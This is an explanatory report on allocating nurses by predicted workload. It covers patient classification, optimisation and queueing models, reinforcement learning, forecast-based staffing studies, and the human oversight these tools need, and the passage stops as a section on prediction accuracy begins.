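# Allocating nurses by predicted workload: the risks of automation and the human oversight it needs

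## How patient need becomes a nurse's assignment

Workload-based nurse allocation means estimating how much nursing care a hospital's patients will need and using the estimate to decide how many nurses work and which patients each nurse looks after. Nurses have long done this by hand, with a form and a whiteboard. Hospitals now use software for parts of the job. The software forecasts the need from the electronic health record (the digital chart in which staff record observations, treatments and care) and sometimes also proposes the roster or the assignment.

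Acuity means how ill a patient is and therefore how much nursing care they need. Nursing workload is the nursing time that a patient or ward requires over a stated period, such as a twelve-hour shift. A full ward of patients who are nearly ready to go home can need less nursing time than a half-empty ward of sicker patients, so the number of patients is only a rough guide to workload.

### Three decisions

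Scheduling determines which nurses work which shifts. *Charge Nurse Expertise* (Meyers, 2019), a dissertation based on interviews with 11 charge nurses and a survey of 135, reports that in most American hospitals the ward manager supervises scheduling four to six weeks ahead. The manager follows hospital-wide rules on overtime and local customs about seniority and holidays. Mistakes at this stage are fairly easy to fix because there are weeks left to swap shifts or find cover, though the swaps disrupt nurses' private lives.

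Shift staffing determines how many nurses a ward gets for the next shift and what skills they have. It starts about 48 hours beforehand, and in larger hospitals a central staffing office runs it. If a ward is short, its own nurses get a phone call first. The office then tries a pool of nurses who move between wards, an agency, or another ward. If a ward has too many nurses, someone stays at home on call or works elsewhere. A mistake at this stage leaves the whole ward short, with only hours to fix it. One of Meyers's respondents described two absences that left two nurses coming on duty for 20 patients. The respondent and another night nurse stayed two hours after their shift ended, until the hospital could send someone.

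Patient assignment determines which nurse on a shift cares for which patients. The charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, normally makes the assignment, usually for the next shift and often in about half an hour. A bad assignment gives one nurse too much work, so that nurse's patients wait while a colleague has time to spare. The problem is easy to miss from outside the ward because the total workload is unchanged and the staffing figures look right.

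### One ward, from the record to the assignment

This example uses an invented ward and invented numbers. On the afternoon before a twelve-hour day shift, the ward has 19 patients. Three are expected to go home early in the morning and four to arrive, so the forecast is 20. The record lists diagnoses, drugs, drips, recent observations and the help each patient needs with washing and eating. A nurse with a form, or a program, uses this information to place each expected patient in a care level. This method is called a patient classification system, and it gives each level a standard amount of nursing time.

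| Care level | Patients | Nursing hours per patient, day shift | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mostly independent | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 2: regular treatment and help | 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 3: unstable or fully dependent | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Whole ward | 20 | | 50 |

If a nurse can give ten hours of care in a twelve-hour shift, after breaks and handover, then 50 hours of care require five nurses. Someone then compares that number with the roster. If one of the five calls in sick and nobody replaces them, each of the remaining four has 12.5 hours of work to do in ten hours.

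With five nurses present, each can take four patients, but a nurse's workload depends on which four. Suppose the sickest patients are close together near the nurses' station. A split by room order might give one nurse three level 3 patients and one level 2 patient, which is 16 hours of work, and another nurse four level 1 patients, which is six. Splitting by hours instead can give every nurse exactly ten hours. Four nurses each take one level 3 patient, one level 2 patient and two level 1 patients, and the fifth takes the four remaining level 2 patients. Optimisation programs search for splits of this kind under many more constraints.

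Some wards do assign patients to nurses by room order. *Burden of nursing care* describes a nurse's shift on a 30-bed internal medicine service where clinic policy divided patients by bed number. His 12 patients needed more care than all the others on the service. Two were at imminent risk of sudden death, and three needed teaching about insulin before going home that day.

People can intervene at every stage. A nurse can correct the chart or the care level before anyone adds up the hours. A manager can reject the forecast, perhaps because a surgeon has just cancelled a day's operations. A senior nurse can staff the ward above or below the required figure and choose whom to move. The charge nurse can change any pairing and keeps adjusting them during the shift as patients come and go. The nurse who receives the assignment can object to it. Changing or rejecting what software has produced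 is called an override.

How much nurses' judgement counts depends on the decision. For *It's not just about the numbers*, Allen, Jacob and colleagues (2023) observed staffing meetings and interviewed staff at six National Health Service organisations in England and Wales. When moving nurses between wards each day, senior nurses trusted colleagues' judgement over the figures. The figures could mislead. On one English ward, three mental health patients each needed one-to-one care, which the workload tool did not count, so the ward showed as green and appeared to have staff to spare. In the twice-yearly reviews that set a ward's normal staffing, however, managers wanted data, and some dismissed nurses' unquantified concerns as anecdote. A ward sister who explains what the tool missed may therefore get extra staff for the afternoon but fail to persuade the hospital when it sets next year's posts.

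Allen and colleagues also found a weakness in the first step, data entry. Nurses put patients first on the busiest shifts, so the record is likely to be least complete when the workload is highest.

### Where the hours come from

A figure such as 4.5 hours of care for a level 3 patient traditionally comes from following nurses with a stopwatch. For *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts*, researchers timed direct and indirect care over 192 nurse-shifts on nine units of a teaching hospital. Care time rose with acuity, but within each acuity category it was highest in the morning and lowest at night. A hospital that applies one average to every shift will therefore tend to understaff its mornings.

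Classification systems differ in how finely they divide patients. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* used the Rush Medicus system, which has 29 items and four patient groups. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* used the ATIC system, which has ten categories, each equivalent to a number of registered-nurse hours per patient per day. Subtracting the hours required from the hours available then gives a daily surplus or shortfall.

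Early instruments relied on staff to rate patients. The Therapeutic Intervention Scoring System dates from the 1970s and, according to *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians’ Cognitive Load*, was used both to measure how ill a patient was and to predict nursing workload. Such systems assume that sicker patients receive more interventions. Once hospitals recorded those interventions electronically, a program could count them and compute an acuity score without a nurse rating the patient. Electronic records also let researchers test a classification system on far more patients than observers with stopwatches could follow. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring patient acuity and nursing care needs in South Korea*, compared one hospital's system with two others using more than 50,000 patients' records.

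Machine learning can be used to set the boundaries between levels from data. For *Development of a Machine Learning–Based Patient Classification System for a Gastroenterology Ward*, researchers used a year of hospital records to calculate how much nursing care each patient had received in 24 hours, then fitted a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of branching questions. They refined and checked the system on 357 further patients, and the final version had two main categories and five subcategories. Hospital records can show the care patients received, but on a ward that was short of nurses, this is less than the care they needed. A model that closely fits such data will underestimate how much care patients need.

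### What a charge nurse weighs besides hours

Meyers sorted what her 11 interviewees said into 23 factors. Acuity came up most often, followed by continuity, specific treatments and the nurse's competence. Several of the charge nurses still distrusted their acuity tool. One pointed out that a patient with three chest tubes, tube feeding and incontinence can get the same score of 6 as a patient who is pulling out his drips and has a security guard at the bedside, although the nurse's day is very different with each. In the survey, 111 of 129 respondents had asked the staff nurses about the patients before making their most recent assignment, but only 61 had consulted an acuity system.

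Continuity means assigning nurses the same patients they had the day before. It spares nurses and patients from starting afresh, and charge nurses often pencil in those pairs first. They seem to consider it less often when the assignment is difficult. In one survey, 97 of 129 respondents had considered it in their latest assignment, compared with 51 of 107 when they recalled a particularly hard one. Sometimes a charge nurse deliberately breaks continuity because the nurse and patient have fallen out, or because the patient is too draining for any nurse to have two days in a row.

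Skill is harder to put in a table than seniority. Meyers's interviewees knew who had come from a hospice and was at ease with dying patients, and who could not bear eye injuries. Charge nurses keep the sickest patients away from new graduates, but they may rearrange a whole assignment so that a trainee gets a patient with a chest tube, which she has to learn to manage. One interviewee described a night with five nurses, whom a calculation of required staffing would count equally. Three were on their first, second and fifth nights after orientation, and the most experienced had been on the unit for nine months.

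Room location also affects how patients should be assigned. *Integrated patient-to-room and nurse-to-patient assignment in hospital wards* (Brandt, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which nurses spent a substantial part of their time walking, and others suggesting that fewer nurses per room means fewer infections carried between rooms. Both are reasons to give a nurse neighbouring beds, but doing so makes it harder to split the work evenly. One survey respondent, whose hospital had fixed zones to reduce falls, complained that it was now hard to spread acuity evenly among nurses.

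A frightened family can take up an hour of a nurse's time that a list of the patient's drips and dressings would not predict, and some of Meyers's interviewees wanted a computer program to take account of families. A patient who speaks only Spanish is more work for a nurse who doesn't speak it than for one who grew up with it, so the hours in the table depend partly on which nurse is assigned. In the practical guide *8 steps for making effective nurse-patient assignments*, Allen (2018) adds to the things to consider a nurse's duties outside the ward, such as being on call for another unit or answering emergencies elsewhere in the hospital.

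### Fixed ratios

A nurse-to-patient ratio sets the largest number of patients one nurse may have. In some places it is law; Meyers quotes an account of an American newborn unit where the limit was three infants per nurse. Many hospitals without a legal ratio similarly use a staffing grid, a table that converts the number of patients into a number of nurses. Meyers reports that most American hospitals staff shifts from a grid, and several of her interviewees said that their hospitals did not allow acuity to influence staffing at all. In those hospitals, acuity affects only how the nurses on shift divide the patients.

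On the invented ward, a ratio of one nurse to five patients gives four nurses for 20 patients, regardless of their needs. The workload calculation gave five. If all 20 patients were at level 1, the workload would fall to 30 hours, which requires three nurses, one fewer than the ratio gives. Staffing by workload also depends on charts, care levels and standard hours that few people on the ward could check, whereas anybody can check a ratio by counting. A hospital can use a ratio as a minimum and add nurses when the workload is high, which keeps some of the advantages of both methods.

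Neither method increases the number of nurses available. In *Evaluation of nursing care delivery methods using in a university hospital*, a nurse in charge explained that intensive care needed one nurse for every two beds. Three nurses worked each shift, so two of them took three patients each and the third took two.

### The case for automation

Manual assignment is often uneven. In *Work Allocation Justice in Saudi Nursing*, 15 of 17 participants reported unfair allocation, and one said that friends of the charge nurse got the lighter patients. The other two credited their better experience to charge nurses who were open and consistent. These are the nurses' own accounts, from a small group, but a program can also offer consistency. Allocation can be uneven without favouritism, too. The two intensive care units in *Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models* allocated patients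 by proximity without measuring workload, and the most complex patients ended up unevenly spread.

Another argument for automation is the time it could save. A roster has to reconcile leave, overtime rules, seniority and personal requests over several weeks, and computers do this kind of clerical work well. Assigning nurses to patients is quicker but has to be done every shift. Respondents to Meyers's survey took an average of 25 minutes to make their latest assignment and 36 minutes to make a hard one, and one of her interviewees recalled a hard one that took four hours. Most of the charge nurses she interviewed also made assignments for a shift they would not be working, and a night nurse admitted that her guesses about the daytime workload were sometimes very wrong.

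Manual methods are also slow to react. A grid filled in from yesterday's patient count won't reflect a patient's deterioration at noon, and managers in the British study described staffing plans that became unworkable within two hours. Othman, Nashwan and Abujaber (2025), in *Optimising Nurse–Patient Assignments*, argue that machine learning could adjust assignments as patients change, while weighing skill, language and culture alongside acuity. Their discussion paper presents no new data, and its claims about better outcomes and lower costs concern potential benefits. Existing research focuses more on forecasting than on recommending actions. Darach, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, reviewed 21 studies and classed nine as predictive, five as combining two kinds of analysis, and just one as prescriptive, meaning that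 it recommended an action. The prescriptive study concerned hospital capacity for COVID-19 patients.

A more basic difficulty, according to Meyers, is that hospitals have no standard measure of what a good assignment achieves, so neither a program nor a charge nurse has an agreed target. All 11 charge nurses she interviewed had learned the task on the job, partly by trial and error, and only two had received any feedback on their most recent assignment. Nearly all of them thought a well-made tool would be very useful, though they expected it to be right only 50 to 85 per cent of the time. Seven believed it would save them time. The other four expected to check every pairing themselves, and one wondered whether she would be getting another system to "babysit".

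## What mathematical models show about allocating nurses by forecast

Before a computer can search for a good assignment, someone has to define what makes one assignment better than another. Specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, have done this in several ways. Depending on the definition, different nurses can get the heaviest work, even on the same ward with the same patients.

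### Patient assignment as an optimisation problem

The program has a variable for each pairing of a patient with a nurse, which equals 1 if that nurse cares for that patient and 0 otherwise. A ward with 20 patients and five nurses has 100 such variables. Constraints exclude assignments that the ward could not accept. Each patient needs exactly one nurse, so the five variables for that patient must add up to 1. If a nurse has no training with ventilators, the program sets her variable to 0 for every ventilated patient. A nurse's workload is the sum of the predicted hours for the patients assigned to her, and a constraint can cap it at, say, ten hours. The objective is a formula that scores each permitted assignment, and the program searches for the one with the lowest score.

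A model with whole-number variables like these is an integer program. There are about 95 trillion ways to give each of 20 patients one of five nurses, which is too many to check one at a time. Solvers discard whole groups of assignments at once, but no known method is quick on every case. Brandt and colleagues describe an early model, built by Mullinax and Lawley, of an intensive care nursery in which each nurse could take a limited number of infants, all from the same zone. Mullinax and Lawley found it too hard to solve as an integer program, so they first worked out how many nurses each zone should get and then divided the infants within each zone. This is faster, but a poor choice of how many nurses each zone gets limits how good the final assignment can be.

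Brandt and colleagues' own model is larger because it chooses patients' rooms and nurses together. Walking distance depends on both, so a program that takes the rooms as fixed can do little to shorten it. Their exact version assumes the hospital knows every patient's admission and discharge dates at the start of a planning period that may last several weeks. They also wrote a faster approximate method that a hospital could adapt to handle unexpected arrivals, and tested it on artificial wards and on data from a ward in Amsterdam.

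### How the objective decides who carries the work

In an invented example, a ward has six patients with predicted needs of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, and two nurses, Ann and Ben, who can each give ten hours of care. The predicted need is therefore 16 hours, and 20 are available. The three patients with the highest predicted needs are in neighbouring rooms. Ann looked after them yesterday, while Ben looked after the other three.

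| Objective | Ann's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal workloads | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Shortest walking | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Most continuity | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Least work above ten hours | either split | either split |

Each nurse has three patients in every row, so all of these assignments would satisfy a fixed ratio. Under two of the objectives, Ann has no slack. If two of her patients need her at once, one has to wait even though Ben has four hours to spare. The two splits score equally on the objective of least excess workload because neither gives a nurse more than ten hours of work.

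Real programs usually combine objectives by giving each a weight, which determines how much of one objective the program will give up for another. Starting from Ann's ten hours and Ben's six, the program could swap Ann's 4-hour patient for one of Ben's 2-hour patients. Both nurses would then have eight hours, but two patients would have a new nurse. If the program adds one penalty point for each hour of difference between the nurses, the swap removes four points. It lowers the total penalty only if each broken pairing adds less than two points. Whoever sets the penalty for a broken pairing is therefore deciding how much extra work Ann should do for the sake of continuity, probably without realizing it.

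"Equal" workloads can be defined in several ways. Suppose four nurses could have workloads of 6, 8, 8 and 10 hours or of 7, 7, 9 and 9. The distances from the eight-hour average add up to four hours in both cases, so a program that minimises that total scores them the same. A program that minimises the variance squares each distance first, which makes large gaps count for more, so it selects 7, 7, 9 and 9. Brandt and colleagues list several models of the same nursery problem that differ mainly in such details.

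The definition matters most when a ward is short-staffed. If two nurses with ten hours each have 24 hours of work between them, the total excess is four hours however they divide it, provided each takes at least ten. A program that minimises total excess therefore scores a split of 14 and ten hours the same as 12 each. Squaring each nurse's excess before adding them up, or minimising the largest individual workload, would rule out the uneven split.

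Some objectives affect people who aren't in the assignment. Brandt and colleagues mention a model by Marzouk and Kamoun that minimises the number of nurses on a shift. If a third nurse joined Ann and Ben, balancing their workloads would give them 6, 5 and 5 hours. Minimising the number of nurses would leave Ann and Ben with eight hours each and release the third nurse, who might lose a shift's pay or go to an unfamiliar ward.

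Modelers also have to choose how to measure workload. Sir and colleagues, whose work Brandt and colleagues review, built four versions of the problem, using indicators from a patient classification system, scores from a survey of the individual nurses, or both. An assignment that is perfectly even by the classification system can be uneven by the nurses' own scores, and the program's output doesn't show which measure is right.

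### When one prediction is wrong

In the equal split, Ann has patients who need 4, 2 and 2 hours of care, and Ben has patients who need 3, 3 and 2. If one of Ann's 2-hour patients deteriorates and needs 5 hours, Ann has 11 hours of work but can do only 10. Ben still has 8. The ward needs 19 of its 20 available hours, so a manager looking at the total would see enough staff, yet an hour of care for Ann's patients will be late or missing.

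The problem is easy to fix. Moving Ann's other 2-hour patient to Ben would give her nine hours of work and him ten, or Ben could do an hour of Ann's work without changing the assignment. A program that runs once before the shift can't make either change, so someone on the ward has to notice the problem and be free to depart from the computed assignment.

Stochastic programming is meant to allow for such errors in advance. The program takes several possible outcomes for each patient, with a probability for each, rather than one predicted figure, and looks for the assignment with the best average result. Suppose two of the 2-hour patients are unstable, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of needing five hours. If Ann has both of them and the 4-hour patient, the expected excess is 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes, a shift. If Ben has all three 2-hour patients and Ann has the 4-hour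 patient and both 3-hour patients, the expected excess falls to 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, because Ben has spare time for the unstable patients.

A program that replaced each unstable patient's range with its average, 2.6 hours, would miss this. Using the averages, nobody exceeds ten hours in either split, so the two look equally good. Ann may disagree, because she has a full ten hours of work for certain, while Ben has only six on the 64 per cent of shifts when neither unstable patient deteriorates. Even so, the split that looked unfair in the table protects patients from delays better than the other.

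Punnakitikashem and colleagues used a stochastic integer program to minimise nurses' excess workload, according to Brandt and colleagues. They compared it with random assignment, a simple rule, and an integer program that used average needs. Guarding against unexpectedly high needs requires more data, because a hospital must estimate how likely each patient is to need more care as well as how much care to expect. If the hospital underestimates the chance that patients deteriorate together, such as during an outbreak, the program will leave too little spare nursing capacity.

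### Queueing models of a shift

An hours-per-patient figure also doesn't show when the work arrives. Patients call, get help, rest and call again, so a nurse with six hours of work in a shift can still have three patients waiting at once. *Patient Assignment and Prioritization for Multi-Stage Care with Reentrance* (Liu, Lu and Shi, 2024) presents a queueing model of this pattern. In the model, a type 3 patient needs a nurse three times before going home, and a type 5 patient five times. In each short period, a nurse has a certain chance of finishing with the current patient, and a resting patient has a certain chance of calling again.

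Two nurses with four patients each can have very different workloads. If the first nurse's patients each need one more visit and the second's each need five, the first nurse has 4 visits left and the second has 20.

Liu and colleagues compared two rules for assigning a new admission to a nurse. The first chooses the nurse whose waiting patients have the lowest total penalty for waiting. The second counts all of a nurse's patients, including those who are resting, and adds up the visits they will need later. Suppose one nurse has four resting patients who each need three more visits, while a colleague has one waiting patient who needs one. If every wait carries the same penalty, the first rule assigns the admission to the nurse with four patients, because none of them is waiting. The second assigns it to the colleague, whose patient needs only one visit, compared with 12 for the other nurse's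 patients.

In the simulations, the short-sighted rule did better than the one that looks ahead, and both clearly beat random assignment. Liu and colleagues suggest that looking ahead can underestimate the need to relieve a nurse who already has a backlog. But they scored the rules by a penalty for patients' waiting, not by how evenly work was spread among nurses. Random assignment is also easy to beat because it ignores who is busy. The study doesn't show that either rule would improve on the judgement of a charge nurse, who can see which nurses are busy.

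Liu and colleagues also studied which waiting patient a nurse should help first. The answer depends on how much weight the model gives each patient's wait, so the choice of weights affects who waits longer. If every patient's wait has equal weight, helping those with the fewest remaining visits first clears the queue sooner but leaves the patients with the most needs waiting. If the weight rises steeply with the number of visits a patient still needs, it is better to help the neediest first and let those who are nearly ready to go home wait. For a simplified case with two patients, they proved that there is a threshold at which the better rule changes. They acknowledge that the steepness is difficult to estimate in practice and suggest that managers choose it by weighing the effects on different groups of patients.

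### Reinforcement learning and NurseSchedRL

In reinforcement learning, a program makes many decisions in a simulation, gets a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards decisions that led to higher total rewards. In *NurseSchedRL*, Koduri (2025) applied this method to assigning nurses who visit patients at home. He argues that it suits the task because nobody has a set of ideal assignments for a program to copy. Past assignments reflect staff shortages and improvised compromises, so a program that learned to imitate them would repeat the same faults.

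NurseSchedRL represents nurses and patients as two groups with possible pairings between them. It blocks any pairing in which the nurse is unavailable, the patient isn't waiting or the journey is too long. It then picks one of the remaining pairings or leaves a nurse free. Each assignment earns 2 points, plus 5 for every skill the patient requires and the nurse has. The program subtracts 0.0005 points per kilometre of travel and at most 0.2 for fatigue, and adds a bonus for continuity.

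With these numbers, one extra matching skill affects the score 25 times as much as total exhaustion does, so fatigue can change the choice only between nurses who are almost tied on everything else. The published formula has no term for urgency or for distributing work evenly, although the program takes urgency as an input and Koduri describes the reward as covering it. A nurse with many skills would tend to keep getting assignments for as long as she was available.

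In the experiment, GPT-5, a language model, generated 40 fictional nurses with skills, locations and starting levels of fatigue, and a random process generated the patients. Over 5,000 rounds of training, the total reward rose from about −32 to about +3, with most of the gain in the first 3,000. These totals are hard to interpret. Under the printed formula, a permitted assignment within a short drive earns roughly 1.8 points or more, and one with a single matching skill earns nearly 7, so the negative totals must include penalties that the formula leaves out. Koduri attributes them to broken constraints and poor early choices. He also reports that the program beat simpler methods but gives no figures for them, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether the comparison was fair.

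The techniques differ in how much a hospital has to know beforehand. An integer program needs one number per patient, and if it finishes, its answer is provably the best for those numbers. A stochastic program also needs probabilities. A queueing model needs estimates of how often patients call and how long each visit takes. Reinforcement learning needs a realistic simulated ward for training, and its result isn't provably the best available. Once trained, though, it can react quickly, which matters if patients arrive all day. Brandt and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Koduri all tested their methods on a computer, so their results don't cover what happens when a nurse objects, a patient refuses to move or the charge nurse knows something that isn't in the program's data.

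### Why staffing to the average is wrong

Most of these models take the number of nurses as given. Choosing that number from a forecast is a separate problem, because the forecast will be wrong by some amount on nearly every shift. Overestimating the need means paying a spare nurse for the shift, while underestimating it leads to late treatment, unsafe workloads and perhaps overtime.

Suppose a ward needs ten nurses on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the need follows a bell curve. Staffing to the average leaves the ward short on half of all shifts. Now suppose a shortage of one nurse is four times as costly as a surplus of one. Consider adding nurses gradually and ask whether the next one is worthwhile. If F is the probability that the ward already has enough, the next nurse is surplus with probability F and costs 1 unit. With probability 1 − F she fills a gap and saves 4 units.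 She is worth adding as long as

4 × (1 − F) > F,

which means as long as F is below 4/5. The best staffing level is therefore the 80th percentile of need, the level that is sufficient on 80 per cent of shifts. On a bell curve that lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the answer is 10 + 0.84 × 1.5, or about 11.3 nurses.

Staffing at ten has an expected cost of about 3.0 units per shift. Staffing at 11.3 reduces that to about 2.1, a saving of 30 per cent. If the ward must choose a whole number, 11 has the lowest expected cost, though the ward will still be short on about one shift in four. Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

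The calculation also shows the value of better forecasts. If the standard deviation fell from 1.5 to 1, the 80th percentile would drop from 11.3 to 10.8, and the ward could safely manage with half a nurse less. But the result depends on the four-to-one ratio, which data about patient numbers cannot supply. The best staffing level is the average if shortage and surplus count equally, but the 90th percentile, or 11.9 nurses, if a shortage counts nine times as much. A hospital that considers only its wage bill and ignores delays to patients will choose a lower ratio than a patient would.

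Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026), in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, simulated this trade-off with records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American intensive care patients. Each run simulated a unit of 30 patients, and a model estimated each patient's chance of needing vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, within 24 hours. The simulated hospital needed two hours' notice to bring in a nurse, who then stayed for eight hours. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of using the forecast to set the number of nurses.

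| Staffing policy | Staffing cost | Shortage, nurse-hours | Surplus, nurse-hours | Average shortage in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 19.9 | 22.9 | 26.4 | 6.49 |
| Respond after demand appears | 33.9 | 14.4 | 120.6 | 0.60 |
| Average plus a safety margin | 27.2 | 14.8 | 72.4 | 0.62 |
| Smoothed forecast plus a margin (proposed) | 23.4 | 16.6 | 46.3 | 4.44 |
| Perfect foresight | 19.3 | 0 | 10.6 | 0 |

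Among the policies a hospital could actually follow, staffing to the average cost the least and had the worst shortages. The proposed policy is a compromise that costs less than the plain safety margin but leaves the unit short more often, with much larger worst shortages. Whether the savings justify those shortages again depends on how much a shortage costs. Both policies use a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this corresponds to the 90th percentile, which is the right target if a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus.

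Yang and colleagues also tested forecasts that were consistently wrong. When they multiplied every predicted risk by 1.3, the average shortage fell slightly, from 16.6 to 14.5 nurse-hours. When they multiplied by 0.7, it nearly doubled to 30.3, and the shortage in the worst tenth of runs rose from 28.3 to 59.3. They call their method robust to biased forecasts, which is fair for overestimates but not for underestimates of this size. Underestimating also cut the staffing cost by about a quarter, from 23.4 to 17.3, so a manager who watched only the budget would mistake the faulty forecast for an improvement.

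The simulation simplifies real staffing. It assumes that the number of nurses required equals the number of patients who need one kind of drug, that all nurses are interchangeable, and that patients deteriorate independently. It is useful for comparing policies because it tests each one on the same simulated patients.

### Staffing an emergency department in two stages

A hospital can schedule a basic team of nurses in advance and call in more later, at higher pay. Hu, Chan and Dong (2025) call these two groups base staff and surge staff. In *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing*, they worked out how large the base staff should be.

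Their reasoning extends the newsvendor rule. Suppose base nurses earn $45 an hour and surge nurses $67.50, the rates that Hu and colleagues used. One more base nurse costs $45 an hour whether or not the department is busy, and saves $67.50 an hour whenever the department would otherwise have called someone in. Scheduling her is worthwhile if that happens on at least two-thirds of shifts. So in the basic version of the model, the department should schedule few enough base nurses that it expects to need surge staff on two-thirds of shifts. In the earlier example, where the average need was ten nurses and the standard deviation 1.5, the base team would be about 9.4 nurses instead of 11.3. The saving depends on enough nurses being willing to come in at short notice, and it shifts much of the uncertainty from the hospital's budget to those nurses, who can't be sure when they will work.

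Calling in surge staff is worthwhile only if a late forecast can reduce the uncertainty enough. Some variation in patient arrivals is due to chance, and its spread grows with the square root of the average number of patients. Other variation has causes that a forecast may detect, such as influenza or the weather. In Hu and colleagues' model, the spread of this second kind grows as the average raised to a power, α. They proved that surge staffing brings large savings when α is above one half, because the detectable variation then outweighs chance in a busy department. They estimated α at 0.77 for a New York emergency department with more than 90,000 patients a year. At that value, a department with four times as many patients has twice the chance variation but nearly three times the variation that a forecast might detect.

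They then simulated a year in this department. The early forecast used the day of the week and whether it was a day or night shift. The late forecast added recent arrivals, the weather, how ill recent patients had been and internet searches for words such as "flu", but it was only about 12 per cent more accurate. Even so, for the same standard of service, the two-stage plan cost between 10 and 16 per cent less than a plan without surge staff, a saving of $1.6 million to $3.1 million a year. Part of the saving came from counting the patients already in the department just before each shift.

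The savings are relative to another mathematical plan, so we don't know what the hospital would have saved compared with its actual practice. Hu and colleagues also fitted the forecasts to the same year they simulated, which makes the forecasts look better than they would in a new year. In the simulation, the department could request extra nurses immediately before a shift and always get them.

Another of their experiments shows the danger of trusting a late forecast too much. They kept the total uncertainty constant and varied how much of it remained after the late forecast. Once the standard deviation of the remaining error reached half that of the original uncertainty, a policy that treated the late forecast as exact cost more than never calling surge nurses. A policy that allowed for the error still cost less than never calling them, although its cost rose from about 131 to 157 units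 as the forecast got worse.

A real department later tried the method. *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports on 57 days of ordinary staffing in 2022, followed by 69 days in which nursing leaders received a daily email with a recommended number of nurses for the next day. After adjusting for patient numbers, waits and other differences, the researchers estimated that staffing cost $162 an hour less under the new system, which would amount to $1.4 million a year. The average wait rose by about four minutes, from 0.49 to 0.55 hours. Length of stay and the share of patients who left without being seen did not change significantly.

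The saving is hard to attribute to the recommendations, because the department mostly failed to meet them. On average, it had 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than the system advised. For day shifts, the leaders reported following the advice 17 per cent of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 41 per cent of the time. The published averages imply about 21.1 nurses on duty before the change and 18.6 after it. With the missing 3.5, the department would have had about 22.1 on duty, more than under the old method. Presumably, some of the saving came from being unable to find nurses the department wanted.

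The department's nursing staff also shrank over the same period, from 60 to 53, and the number with more than five years' experience fell from 18 to 13. The pilot took place at one site, with no comparison department. Hu and colleagues also estimated that each nurse below the recommended level added about two minutes to a patient's wait, and that falling more than 20 per cent below added a further 2.3 minutes. They see this as a reason to follow the recommendations more strictly, but a department that can't find nurses can't do so. The researchers suggest higher pay for shorter notice, and warn that frequent late calls could increase stress and feel unfair if the same people always get them.

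### How incomplete charting could feed back into staffing

All of these calculations assume that staffing does not affect forecast errors. But if the software estimates need from the chart, staffing can affect the next forecast. A nurse with too many patients has less time to record the care she gives, and a program that counts recorded care will then estimate a lower need.

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let r be the last shift's staffing divided by its true need, so that r = 1 means enough nurses. Suppose that

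charted need ÷ true need = 0.3 + 0.6r.

This could mean that monitors and other equipment record 30 per cent of the need automatically, while nurses record the rest only when they have time. Suppose also that the true need stays constant and that the hospital staffs each shift to match exactly the need charted on the previous shift.

The ward begins fully staffed, with r = 1, but the chart captures only 90 per cent of the need, so the next shift has r = 0.9. Nurses on that shift have less time to chart, and they record 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.84 of the need. The next values are about 0.80 and 0.78, and the sequence settles at 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. The initial 10 per cent undercount therefore grows into a 25 per cent shortfall. On a ward that needs 50 hours of care per shift, the software would allocate 45 hours, then 42, and eventually 37.5.

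The final shortfall equals the initial undercount divided by 1 minus the coefficient of r, here 0.1 ÷ 0.4. It is therefore very sensitive to how strongly charting depends on staffing. With the same 10 per cent undercount at full staffing, a coefficient of 0.3 would lead to a shortfall of 14 per cent, and a coefficient of 0.8 to one of 50 per cent. None of the studies described here measured this coefficient. Allen and colleagues' findings about data entry on busy shifts support the direction of the effect but don't show its size. Yang and colleagues' simulation shows how much damage an underestimate can do, but in their model a shortage doesn't alter the next forecast.

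Several changes to the assumptions would stop the spiral. If charting didn't depend on staffing, the shortfall would stay at 10 per cent. If nurses charted everything whenever the ward was fully staffed, there would be no initial undercount, and the ward would recover from a bad shift. If the charted share were 0.4 + 0.6r, a ward at 80 per cent of its need would get 88 per cent next time and drift back towards 100. A hospital could measure the undercount on well-staffed shifts and correct for it by dividing every charted total by 0.9. Undercharting would affect forecasts based on diagnoses and planned treatments less than those based on completed notes. Nurses might also finish their charts after the shift, which would protect the forecast but take up their own time.

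Rounding can also prevent or limit the decline. The ward that needs 50 hours has five nurses working ten hours each. If the software recommends 45 hours, or 4.5 nurses, a hospital that rounds up will still send five, so the decline never begins. On a unit that needs 20 nurses, rounding up would slow the decline and stop it at 17. A legal minimum ratio, or a senior nurse who refuses to go below a certain number, would also set a floor. Averaging the charts over several weeks would only delay the decline, because the average would slowly fall too.

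Hospitals would find the spiral hard to spot from the figures they usually watch. Once staffing settles at 75 per cent of the ward's true need, the charted need is also 75 per cent of the true need, so a report that divides staffing by charted need shows 100 per cent coverage. To find the gap, a hospital needs a measurement that doesn't come from the chart, such as an observer's timing of care on the ward or a nurse's own rating of what her patients needed.

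## How accurately nursing workload can be predicted

The calculations above assume a size for the forecast error. Hospital records can show the actual size, which depends on whether a program estimates the present workload or forecasts a future one. An estimate of what patients need now helps a hospital move nurses between wards or divide patients among the nurses on duty. To call in extra nurses for a later shift, a hospital needs a forecast, which is harder to make because some of today's patients will have gone home by then and new ones will be in their beds.

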